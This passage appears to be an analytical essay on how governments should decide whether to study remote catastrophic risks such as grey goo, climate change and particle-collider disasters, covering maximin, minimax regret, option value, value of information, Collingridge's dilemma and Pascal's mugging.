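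Under the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), agencies should still assess the costs and benefits of a regulation and its alternatives, including not regulating. But Shapiro sees a later White House memo as a further blow to cost–benefit analysis. That weakens one of Phillips-Robins's reasons for rejecting precaution, which was that cost–benefit analysis had become too entrenched in American government to replace.

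In a passage that Sunstein quotes, the reinstated circular suggests that an agency lacking data might defer its decision "pending further study", and it warns that delay and data-gathering have costs. However, the circular applies only to regulations that agencies issue, so it does not help a government decide whether to fund research on a technology that nobody is yet proposing to regulate.

### Whether maximin favours study

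Research on assemblers seems at first to be an ideal case for maximin. Nobody had a probability for grey goo, and the outcome was unacceptable. Maximin also requires that people care little about the gains they give up by following it. That condition is easy to meet here, because refusing to fund the study would save only a few salaries.

Grey goo could happen whether or not anybody studied it. Phillips-Robins raises this problem about pandemics, arguing that maximin "provides no guidance" to a policymaker looking for a policy that rules out the worst case, because none does. Rawls's second condition requires maximin to guarantee people a minimum, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the minimum must be one they can accept. Studying assemblers does not guarantee such a minimum.

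Maximin can count against a remedy that might work. The encyclopedia describes an example of Hansson's in which a lake is dying. Some scientists think iron acetate would save it, others that the lake will recover by itself, and others that it will die whatever anybody does. The chemical would harm animals that drink from the lake. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst result of adding the chemical is −17, because the lake may die anyway. The worst result of doing nothing is −12, so doing nothing is the maximin choice. Hansson accepts this result and considers doing nothing the precautionary choice.

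Study has the same structure. Let the research cost 1 unit and the catastrophe 1,000, and suppose there are three possibilities.

| | Study would prevent the catastrophe | No catastrophe either way | Catastrophe either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | −1 | −1 | −1,001 |
| No study | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

Maximin favors forgoing the study, because the worst outcome is catastrophe either way and the study's cost makes it one unit worse. If money is worthless once everybody is dead, the worst outcomes are equal and the rule is indifferent. Both results hold however promising the research is. If a ban could reliably prevent the catastrophe, maximin would favor the ban over the study.

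One way to repair the argument is to compare regrets instead of worst outcomes. The regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. In the table, the greatest regret from studying is 1, the wasted cost, and the greatest from not studying is 999. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is the study. Following it would also mean adding iron acetate to the lake. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke, who support the rule, showed that it can justify precautions even when people are unsure the precautions will work, if the damage would be large enough.

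But adding a single possibility can reverse the result of minimax regret. Suppose there is a fourth possibility, in which the researchers work out how to build an assembler and thereby cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. Studying then scores −1,001, where not studying would have scored 0. The greatest regret from studying rises to 1,001, which exceeds the 999 from not studying, so the rule now favors not studying. This happens however far-fetched the fourth possibility is. The rule also favors studying any catastrophe that study might conceivably prevent, so it provides no way to choose among a thousand imagined ones.

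What the argument needs is a premise about the effects of research. With the figures in the table, the study is worth its cost in expected value if

(chance that it prevents the catastrophe) − (chance that it causes one) > 1/1,000

where 1/1,000 is the cost of the study divided by the loss. The overall probability of the catastrophe does not appear in this condition. People who have no idea how likely grey goo is could still have grounds for thinking that a particular piece of research would make it less likely. A supernova near the solar system would be as bad as grey goo, but astronomers who studied the danger could do nothing to stop one, so its horror gives no reason to study it as a protection. An asteroid on a collision course is different, because engineers who learned of it decades ahead might be able to deflect it.

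Funders should not try to test this condition by calculation. If extinction costs $600 trillion, a $1 million study has to reduce the probability of extinction by only one in 600 million, and nobody could show that a proposal fails such a test. Phillips-Robins's demand for a case in words is more useful. The researchers should be able to describe what they might find, who would act on it and how that would make the catastrophe less likely, and they should have no comparably good reason to think that the work would make it more likely. These are claims about people and methods, and a funder can check them without assigning a probability to the catastrophe.

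Some useful research would still fail this test. If a chemist proved that assemblers were impossible, the proof would not prevent a catastrophe, because assemblers could never have caused one. But it would be useful, since nobody would need to spend money on precautions against grey goo.

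## Irreversible harm and the value of finding out early

Proof that assemblers were impossible, like early evidence that they were dangerous, would be valuable because it would change how people act. Economists have worked out how to measure that value, starting with irreversible decisions.

### Two meanings of "irreversible"

Every loss is irreversible in some sense, so Sunstein asks what environmentalists mean when they stress the word. Sometimes they mean a loss of flexibility. Anyone who takes an irreversible step gives up the chance to decide differently after learning more. For example, people have more reason to learn about each other before they marry where divorce is difficult than where it is easy.

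At other times environmentalists call a harm irreversible because it destroys something unique. If tigers die out, neither money nor another species can replace them. Sunstein argues that people value tigers differently from money, so anyone who treats their extinction as just a large financial cost has misunderstood the loss. He does not conclude that tigers are infinitely valuable, since people will pay only so much to protect them.

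The loss of something unique and the loss of a chance to learn can occur separately, though grey goo would involve both. A company that builds a factory suited to a single product can no longer wait to learn more about demand, and it cannot get its money back if demand collapses, but the world has lost nothing unique. If a town demolishes its medieval church after learning everything it ever will about it, the town loses something unique but gives up no chance to learn.

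A loss must be serious as well as irreversible to justify special precautions. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but does not call for them. Thinking about what is unique helps people see how serious a loss is, though Sunstein admits that it does not show which policy to adopt. Flexibility is easier to put into practice, because economists can calculate how much it is worth paying to keep a choice open.

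### Paying to keep a choice open

The calculation goes back to two papers from 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and one by the economist Claude Henry. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined officials deciding whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to loggers. The officials did not yet know how much either use would be worth, and nobody could restore the forest once it was logged. Arrow and Fisher argued that the officials should reduce the expected benefits of logging to reflect the options it would destroy. Economists call the value of those options "option value", or "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older concept with the same name.

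The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost–benefit analysis, explains the idea with a choice between a forest and farmland. In a similar example with different numbers, a government can clear a forest now or decide in ten years. Farming would be worth 20 over the first ten years and 80 after that. The standing forest is worth 10 over the first ten years. After that, it is worth 140 if biologists find valuable medicinal plants there and nothing if they don't, and the two results are equally likely.

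| | First ten years | Afterwards | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Commit to keeping it for good | 10 | 70, the average of 140 and 0 | 80 |
| Wait for the biologists, then choose | 10 | 110, the average of 140 and 80 | 120 |

An official who compares only the first two rows will clear the forest. Waiting is better by 20, which is the option value. The government gains this amount because it can keep the forest if the biologists find the plants and still farm the land if they do not.

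Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that option value disappears if the government will learn nothing by waiting, or if it could not change its plans after learning. The benefits lost by waiting can also exceed the value of the information. If farming were worth 45 over the first ten years instead of 20, clearing the forest now would bring 125 and waiting would still bring 120. The government should then clear the forest now, even though the loss would be permanent.

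There is little evidence on how large option values are in practice. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified conserving more of them. But the option value mattered much less than conventional valuation questions, such as how much the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

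### Sunstein's irreversible harm principle

Sunstein turned option value into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should spend or give up something now to keep the "option" of preventing it later. Sunstein calls this approach "act, then learn" and contrasts it with "wait and learn", in which people take no burdensome action until the evidence is clearer.

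Posner used the same reasoning about climate change. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that waiting for better evidence has practically irreversible effects. Modest cuts in emissions now would therefore give us the option of slowing or stopping global warming later at a lower cost, partly because they would encourage engineers to develop cleaner technology.

However, precautions can also be irreversible. A country that replaces its coal-fired power stations cannot get the money back if warming turns out to be mild. If it replaces them with nuclear reactors, it may face new irreversible harms. For such reasons, some economists have concluded that uncertainty and irreversibility together support spending less on cutting emissions now. The principle alone is not enough to determine which irreversible loss to avoid. Sunstein thinks the likely losses from climate change justify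 larger cuts, but he reaches this conclusion by comparing the losses on both sides.

A legislature can repeal a ban on a technology, but repeal does not bring back the patients who died without a treatment or reassemble the research teams that broke up. Research usually keeps more choices open, since a government that funds a study can still permit the technology or refuse it. The government cannot recover the money it spent on the study, but the sum is small. The serious exception is a study that shows people how to build something dangerous, because nobody can erase knowledge of a method once it is published.

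Some economists favour waiting because future generations will probably be richer and know more, and so be better able to deal with the damage. Thomas Schelling made this argument about climate change. It works for harms that leave people alive to repair the damage, but grey goo would leave no one alive.

### The value of a perfect study

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company release a new technology. Releasing it brings a benefit of 50 if it is safe, and causes a disaster with a value of −10,000 if it is not. Refusing permission has a value of 0.

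If the chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent, the expected value of going ahead is

0.999 × 50 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 39.95

which is better than 0, so the government should give permission. But suppose scientists could first find out for certain whether the technology is safe. The government would then release it if it were safe and refuse if it were not, which has an expected value of 0.999 × 50 = 49.95. The study is therefore worth up to 10, the difference between 49.95 and 39.95. If it cost more than that, the government would do better to go ahead without it. As Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, observe, it does not pay to buy information for more than its expected value.

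At a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the expected value of going ahead is

0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −50.5

so the government should refuse. With perfect knowledge it could expect 0.99 × 50 = 49.5, and the study is worth up to 49.5.

At 0.1 per cent, the government would have gone ahead without the study, so the study helps only by preventing a disaster. At 1 per cent, it would have refused, so the study helps by showing that a useful technology is safe. A company that expects a refusal may therefore have more reason to want the study than the people who fear its product.

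In general, if *p* is the chance of disaster, a perfect study is worth 10,000*p* or 50(1 − *p*), whichever is smaller.

| Chance of disaster | Expected value of going ahead | Best choice without a study | Most that a perfect study is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 48.995 | Go ahead | 1 |
| 0.1% | 39.95 | Go ahead | 10 |
| 0.5% | −0.25 | Refuse | 49.75 |
| 1% | −50.5 | Refuse | 49.5 |
| 10% | −955 | Refuse | 45 |

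The study is worth most when the chance of disaster is 50/10,050, or about 0.5 per cent, the point at which going ahead and refusing are equally good. Below this point, the study's value falls in proportion to the chance of disaster, so at one in a million it is worth only 0.01. Above this point, its value falls slowly, because the technology is still probably safe and the study would probably allow people to use it.

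The break-even point depends on the size of the loss. If the disaster counted as −1,000,000, the two choices would be equally good if its probability were about 0.005 per cent, and studying a much less likely danger could be very valuable. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applies the idea of perfect information to research on global catastrophic risks, using asteroids and other near-Earth objects as an example. Barrett measures the value of the research by how much more cheaply people could reduce the risk with its results.

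### The value of a fallible study

Real scientists make mistakes. Suppose that the chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent, and that the scientists detect only half of the dangerous technologies and raise a false alarm about a tenth of the safe ones. The government refuses permission after an alarm and otherwise grants it.

- Detecting half of the dangerous technologies saves 0.001 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 5.
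- False alarms about safe ones lose 0.999 × 0.1 × 50 = 4.995.

The study is worth the difference, 0.005, whereas a perfect study would be worth 10. A government that paid even 1 for this study would waste nearly all the money.

This is because safe technologies greatly outnumber dangerous ones. A million such decisions would involve 1,000 dangerous technologies and 999,000 safe ones. The scientists would raise 500 genuine alarms and 99,900 false ones, so only about one alarm in 200 would be genuine. Matthews (2025) explains the same effect in cancer screening. If a test's error rates are probably higher than the proportion of people who have the disease, a positive result is most likely wrong. Senior doctors can overlook this even when they have all the figures.

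An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on, because the disaster is 200 times as bad as losing the benefit. After an alarm, the chance of disaster is 0.498 per cent, just above the break-even point. If the false-alarm rate were 11 per cent instead of 10, the government should ignore the alarms and the study would be worth nothing. If the scientists cut the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, the study would be worth about 4.5.

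The same fallible study is worthless if the initial chance of disaster is 1 per cent. If the scientists raise no alarm, the chance falls only to about 0.56 per cent, which is still too high, so the government should refuse regardless of what they report. If the initial chance is 0.5 per cent, the study is worth nearly 20. A poor study can therefore be worth more when the decision is close than a much better study when it is not.

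A study therefore has to discriminate well enough to change somebody's decision, and it has to arrive in time. If the company releases the technology before the scientists finish, even a perfect study of an irreversible harm is worth nothing. Waiting for the results can also reduce the technology's benefit. If the delay reduced it from 50 to 40 at the 0.1 per cent chance, a perfect study would be worth only 0.01.

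American environmental law illustrates the problem with late results. Federal agencies must consider the environmental effects of a major project before committing to it. In a case Sunstein discusses, Judge Stephen Breyer argued that courts should often be ready to halt a project if the agency has not done this. Officials are much less likely to abandon a project that is nearly finished than one they have just begun, so an accurate report may come too late to affect their decision.

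Sunstein also points out that people sometimes benefit from giving up flexibility, as Ulysses did by having his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. A government that expects lobbying from companies could announce, before a study begins, which findings would lead it to refuse permission. That would make the study more valuable, because its results would be more likely to change the decision.

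### Collingridge's dilemma

Learning about a new technology's harms in time to control it is especially hard. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is young, people can control it, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, many companies and users have an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

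People who study a technology early can still influence decisions about it, but they may not be able to tell whether it is dangerous. That becomes easier to tell later, when it may be too late to influence any decisions.

The dilemma is worst when people can learn about a technology only by using it. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish this kind of learning from research that people can do separately. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off a coast. In such cases, the prospect of learning strengthens the argument for some development. But biologists can study the medicinal plants in a forest without cutting it down, and Fisher and Hanemann think most environmental questions are of this kind. Assemblers fall in between, since calculations like Freitas's need no working machine, but people would have to build a replicator to observe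 how it behaves in real soil.

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge wanted to escape the dilemma by choosing technologies that people could correct after discovering a mistake, rather than by relying on better forecasts. He recommended keeping several technical options available instead of depending on one, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. For example, a country with many small power stations of different types can close a faulty type without losing most of its electricity. These remedies extend the time in which learning is useful, but they would not help if a single mistake were enough to destroy the biosphere.

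*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of experience and finds the dilemma less severe than Collingridge's account suggests. A new technology may cause harm in a familiar way. If regulators already understand a pollutant's effects, they do not have to start again when a new machine emits it: "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." It is harder to analyse how a disaster could happen with aircraft and nuclear reactors. But these have relatively few operators, all technically competent, and engineers can build in several layers of protection so that one failure does not lead to a catastrophe.

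The article finds risks harder to manage when the mechanism is new, when the harm depends heavily on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability. It also concedes that control of familiar pollutants has usually lagged behind their spread. People put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone began to clean them up. The cleanup counts as a success only because the environment did not suddenly collapse in the meantime.

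### Whether to act while waiting to learn

Even if scientists are likely to know more in ten years, people have to decide what to do until then. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, examined whether the prospect of learning is a reason to take more precautions now or fewer.

They imagined a society that consumes a useful substance in two periods. The substance may turn out to be toxic, and the damage in the second period depends on how much of the substance has built up. They compared two versions of this society that start with the same probabilities of damage, but only one expects scientists to improve its estimate before the second period. If the society that expects to learn more should consume less in the first period than the other, the prospect of learning supports early precaution.

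Expecting better information affects how much a society consumes now in two opposing ways. The society can adjust its later consumption to the facts, so it expects to be better off and has less reason to make sacrifices now. But its later consumption will also vary more, because it will consume a lot after good news and little after bad news. If the society saves more when its future is uncertain, it will therefore want to consume less now.

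Gollier and colleagues showed which effect is larger in terms of two properties of people's preferences. Risk aversion measures how much they dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how much an uncertain future makes them want to save. If *v* is the function that gives the value of consumption, these are

risk aversion = −*v*″/*v*′

prudence = −*v*‴/*v*″

The prospect of learning justifies consuming less now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. Many economists assume that the value of an extra pound to someone who consumes *c* is proportional to 1/*c*^γ, where a higher γ means greater risk aversion. Under this assumption, the condition holds only if γ is less than 1. At γ = 1, doubling people's consumption halves the value of an extra pound to them, and the prospect of learning doesn't change how much they should consume now.

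If people cannot remove the substance once it has built up, a society that expects to learn more has a further reason to leave less of it behind. In a simulation by Gollier and colleagues with γ = 0.5, expecting the best information they considered, rather than none, reduced early consumption from 10 to 4 when people could remove the substance, and to less than 2 when they could not. At γ = 2, irreversibility still favoured caution but the other effects opposed it, so the overall result could be more or less caution.

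Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the theorem does not show that most societies should act early. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to preserve more flexibility when there is more uncertainty has "a weak economic basis". *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, however, finds that irreversibility supports caution in more cases than economists had recognised. But the effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

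This dispute is about how much people should give up through restrictions before the information arrives, not about whether to study the risk. The model assumes the information is free. Whatever the value of γ, the information cannot make a single rational decision-maker worse off on average, because they can always ignore it. Somebody who rejects early restrictions because of the theorem can therefore still support the research, if it is cheap and safe enough.

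### Where the calculation stops working

The value of a study depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows for grey goo. A range can be enough to set a minimum value. If the chance in the earlier example is between 0.1 and 1 per cent, a perfect study is worth at least 10. But if the range starts at zero, the study may be worth nothing.

The OECD chapter argues that option-value reasoning remains relevant when probabilities are unknown, as long as waiting may reveal something about them. Maximin needs no probabilities, but it cannot replace the option-value calculation because it can count against even a promising study.

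The detection and false-alarm rates may also be unknown. Doctors can measure how often a cancer test is wrong by following the patients. Nobody can do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, such as an AI takeover, which makes it harder to treat research on that risk as a source of warning. Researchers can test parts of their method on smaller failures, but they have to argue that the results apply to the catastrophe.

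In a state of ignorance, the calculation can understate a study's value because it includes only the outcomes that somebody has already listed, and researchers sometimes discover one that nobody had considered. Before 1974, an analyst could have calculated the value of testing whether CFCs were poisonous or flammable, but would have left out the value of discovering that they damaged the ozone layer.

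Ethical study raises a different problem because it may change the values in the calculation instead of the probabilities. Suppose the agreed chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent, and the figure of −10,000 counts only harm to people now alive. Ethicists then persuade the government to also count the people who would never be born, which raises the loss to −100,000. The expected value of going ahead falls from 39.95 to −50.05. The government should now refuse permission, although nobody has learned anything new about the technology.

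An ethical argument about how much future people matter can clearly change a decision, but it is hard to say what its detection rate would be. Scientists who declare a technology safe may later find out that they were wrong, but no later event would show in the same way that ethicists were wrong about this.

The calculation also assumes that all gains and losses can be measured on one scale. Sunstein accepts that people must trade off unlike things, but a single total can hide what they are trading and who benefits. In the example, the company and its customers might receive the whole benefit of 50 while everybody else shares the danger. Ethicists can ask whether the people at risk have agreed to this, and what the company owes them if they have not.

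## Which remote possibilities deserve study

A research council could never list every possible catastrophe, let alone study them all, because anything that does not contradict itself is possible. A new house paint might make everyone infertile in thirty years, and a popular song might inspire a religion whose followers start a nuclear war. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) explains that such stories are easy to invent because causation is chaotic.

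People without a method for sorting stories of unlikely catastrophes tend to consider only those they have already heard about, or only those that suit what they already think. Grey goo became a public worry after Joy wrote about it in a magazine, but that publicity is no evidence that it deserved study more than disasters that no famous author had written about.

### Manson's catastrophe principle

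Manson used the name "catastrophe principle" for a precautionary principle with the lowest possible knowledge condition. Under this principle, if an activity might, for all anyone knows, cause a catastrophe, people should take a remedy, such as stopping the activity. They need no evidence that the activity would cause one, so the principle applies to house paint as well as to fossil fuels.

As Turner and Hartzell explain, Manson's objection to this principle resembles a well-known reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God even if they doubt that he exists, because believers lose little if they are wrong and gain eternal happiness if they are right. Critics answered that for any god who would make belief a good bet, we can imagine another who would make it a terrible one, such as a god who rewards people for following the evidence and severely punishes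 those who believe for safety's sake.

*Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017) retells Manson's example about greenhouse gases. High emissions might cause a catastrophe, so the principle recommends cutting them. But the cuts might conceivably cause a worldwide depression, which might bring militarist governments to power, which might start a nuclear war. The principle therefore also recommends against the cuts. Sunstein's objection to strong principles is similar, but he requires some minimal scientific plausibility on each side, while Manson's objection requires only that a catastrophe be imaginable. Manson's objection therefore works against any remedy, but it defeats only principles that treat the bare possibility of catastrophe as enough to justify precaution.

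Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, thinks philosophers invent strange gods because their work allows it, while the work of safety engineers at nuclear power plants does not. This describes engineers fairly, but they can ignore such far-fetched possibilities only because they have a standard of evidence, which the catastrophe principle lacks.

Proposing a study instead of a ban does not remove the objection, since somebody can always imagine a study that ends in disaster. Research also has side effects that nobody would foresee. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) recounts that, because of an early scenario in which an accelerator destroyed the Earth, the FBI added to its Unabomber watch list the people who wrote a 1993 article reviewing accelerator experiments.

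The objection is weaker against research than against action, however, because researchers do not have to choose between the two imagined catastrophes. A government cannot both cut emissions and leave them alone, but one team can study what emissions do to the climate while another studies what cuts do to the economy. Their results may show that the two catastrophes seemed equally plausible only because nobody had examined them.

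The main difficulty with the principle of studying anything that might be catastrophic is that it produces an endless list of scenarios and no way to decide which to study first.

### How tiny probabilities come to dominate

The council might rank the list by expected loss, the size of each loss multiplied by its probability. A one in a billion chance of killing all 8 billion people then counts as 8 deaths, more than an accident that is certain to kill 5. If the council also counts a trillion people who would otherwise live in the future, the same chance counts as about 1,000 deaths. The possibility with the largest described loss therefore goes to the top of the list, provided that its probability does not shrink as fast as the loss grows.

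Weitzman's dismal theorem shows that fat tails can make the expected loss infinite. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of losing $1 trillion, a 1/4 chance of losing $2 trillion, a 1/8 chance of losing $4 trillion, and so on. Each possibility adds half a trillion dollars to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If each doubling of the loss instead cut its probability to a third, the additions would shrink and the total would be finite. Weitzman thought that climate change might resemble the infinite case, because scientists are unsure about the structure of the climate system and economists cannot put a meaningful value on a collapse. In 2009 he drew on 22 studies to warn of a small but significant chance of ten or even twenty degrees of warming.

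In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He argued that such a catastrophe could occur only if the climate were improbably sensitive to greenhouse gases, the damage were improbably great, and governments and scientists ignored the warning signs for an improbably long time. He also thought that people who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety" over an endless supply of infinitely bad outcomes.

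In *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk*, Bailey reports Nordhaus's calculation that the theorem would have the world pay $10 trillion to prevent a one in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike. Paying that much implies valuing what the asteroid would destroy at $1 trillion trillion. At Posner's minimum figure of $600 trillion for human extinction, the same chance would justify spending $6,000. Such a tiny probability justifies enormous spending only when it is multiplied by an enormous value, and most of the disagreement is about that value.

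Weitzman still had a good point about what to do when experts disagree. Suppose one adviser puts the yearly chance of your house burning down at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. In a calculation of Rendall's, you think the optimist is more likely to be right, by 60 per cent to 40. Insurance costs $200 a year and is worth $500,000 to you after a fire. If you simply believed the optimist, you would value the policy at $50 and not buy it. Taking both advisers into account, the chance of a fire is

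0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046

which makes the policy worth $230. You should buy it, although the person who recommended it is probably wrong.

Rendall uses this reasoning to defend Jonas's rule that the bad forecast should prevail, but only when the possible loss is finite. If the loss were infinite, every action with any chance of causing it would be equally bad, however small or large that chance. When the loss is huge but finite, it matters that high emissions are much more likely than emissions cuts to ruin the planet. Manson's two stories therefore no longer cancel out once people have some reason to think one more likely.

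### Whether people may ignore very small probabilities

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use secret powers to kill a thousand people. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is far too small to matter, so he raises the number to a trillion, and then to a trillion trillion. Unless the probability you assign to his threat falls as fast as the number rises, handing over the wallet eventually has the higher expected value.

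One reply is to treat probabilities below some cutoff as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of fifty-six would die within the next day, a risk that healthy people of that age don't worry about. This kind of rule lets us dismiss the mugger and matches how most people live.

Whether a danger falls below a probability cutoff depends on how people divide it up. Suppose a dam has a thousand parts, each with a 1 in 1 million chance of failing this year and bursting the dam. An engineer who ignores any chance below 1 in 10,000 will ignore every part, although the dam has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting. The engineer can avoid this mistake by adding up the parts' probabilities first, but then somebody has to decide what else to add up, such as the probabilities for all the dams in the country or all the ways humanity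 might end.

A series of trades raises another difficulty. Suppose you can save ten lives for certain, and somebody offers you a 99 per cent chance of saving ten thousand instead. Most people would accept. They might then give up another hundredth of their remaining chance in return for saving a thousand times as many people again. After about 1,375 such trades, they would have a one in a million chance of saving an unimaginable number of people, and would almost certainly save nobody. Anyone who rejects this outcome must refuse one of the trades, and so hold that no number of extra lives is worth a slightly smaller chance of success.

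The council does not have to choose between these two uncomfortable positions. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the larger a possible catastrophe is, the less probable it needs to be to deserve attention. It considers the objection that this principle would forbid almost anything if somebody claimed a large enough catastrophe. Part of its answer is to look at who is raising the concern. The mugger's figure is worthless because he has given no reason for it, and it would be just as worthless if it were ten times as high. A lottery ticket may be less likely to win than the mugger is to be telling the truth, but the organisers can explain how they arrived at the odds.

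### When the safety argument may be wrong

Physicists can give reasons for their estimates of the danger from particle colliders, but their reasoning may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that for very improbable catastrophes, the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the estimate.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A report that calculates the risk gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The full probability is

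P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that the report calculates a risk of one in a billion, that its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

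Mistakes are common enough to make this a serious concern. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. The error may be in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating the Earth, Lord Kelvin calculated that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old.

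The best-known test of the argument is the fear that a collider might destroy the planet. People worried that collisions would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. *Uncertain Risks* (2022) finds no credible source that considers a black-hole disaster likely, but observes that physicists have had trouble excluding it, because experiments are meant to go beyond what people know.

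Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started in New York State in 2000, physicists calculated that its chance of producing a dangerous strangelet was below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation took about thirty steps, so if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. Physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such disasters are rare, but even if they were common, anyone able to consider the question would be on a planet that had escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with a model of when planets form and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

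This episode supports Ord and colleagues on how often experts miss flaws, but it also shows the weakest part of their calculation. The safety argument was flawed, yet the danger turned out to be smaller than the original limit. A flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger, so their result depends on P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. They admit that people have hardly any basis for estimating it. If that figure were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total in their example would stay at about one in a billion. They reply that choosing such a low figure without an argument would be bold, which is true, but they give no argument for their own figure either.

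The failure of one safety argument matters largely to the extent that no others remain. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would not be dangerous. Small black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth, which has survived. If they were both stable and neutral, cosmic rays would have produced black holes that stopped inside very dense stars. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* explains that such stars still exist, which rules out dangerous black holes. If each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a million. The arguments are not fully independent, because the same physicists relied on some of the same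 theories, but relying on three is still much safer than relying on one.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^-40. That number deserves little weight, because the chance that one of the assumptions behind it is wrong must be far greater. MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* (2010) describes a similar concern from the legal scholar Johnson, who was worried that CERN's assurances had changed several times in ten years. The changes show that earlier confidence was premature, but also that physicists were answering new challenges, which is the purpose of studying such risks.

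Ord and colleagues wanted further analysis of the collider's risks by people from several disciplines, including independent checks of the calculations and a "red team" that would try to demonstrate the danger. They did not conclude that the collider should be abandoned. CERN started it without settling their questions, and no catastrophe has followed. By Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

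### Ways of filtering possibilities

The simplest filter is a fixed cut-off. If it were one in a million, the council would study anything more likely than that and ignore the rest. This works for dangers such as asteroid strikes, where scientists can defend a probability estimate. Where no estimate exists, the council would have to invent one to apply the cut-off. Ord and colleagues' example also shows how easily an allowance for error can move a danger across the cut-off.

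The council could instead require a known mechanism, such as the one by which high emissions lead to dangerous warming. Rendall thinks this requirement separates climate change, nuclear war and only a few other threats from the endless supply of imagined catastrophes. Ord and colleagues use the same idea to answer the objection that their argument would forbid people to drop a pencil. Nobody knows of a way a falling pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. Weckert and Moor require a threat to be "credible", a condition Roache criticised. If "credible" means "supported", their condition is a filter of this kind.

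According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik lists signs of a plausible threat, such as coherence with what scientists know, analogy with past cases and precision. He adds that a threat can be plausible even if people think it will almost certainly not happen. Turner and Hartzell warn that a plausibility filter that requires too much evidence will exclude the uncertain cases for which people wanted precaution. It would also have excluded the ozone damage that nobody foresaw before 1974.

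Hansson offers two tests. The first, the test of alternative effects, is whether an opposite outcome is at least as plausible and as important. Nanotechnology could lead to brain implants that control behaviour, for example, but the same implants might restore movement to people with disabilities, so the possibility of misuse does not settle whether to oppose nanotechnology. The second, the test of alternative causes, is whether the outcome is just as plausible without the technology. Nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor, but so might any useful invention funded in its place.

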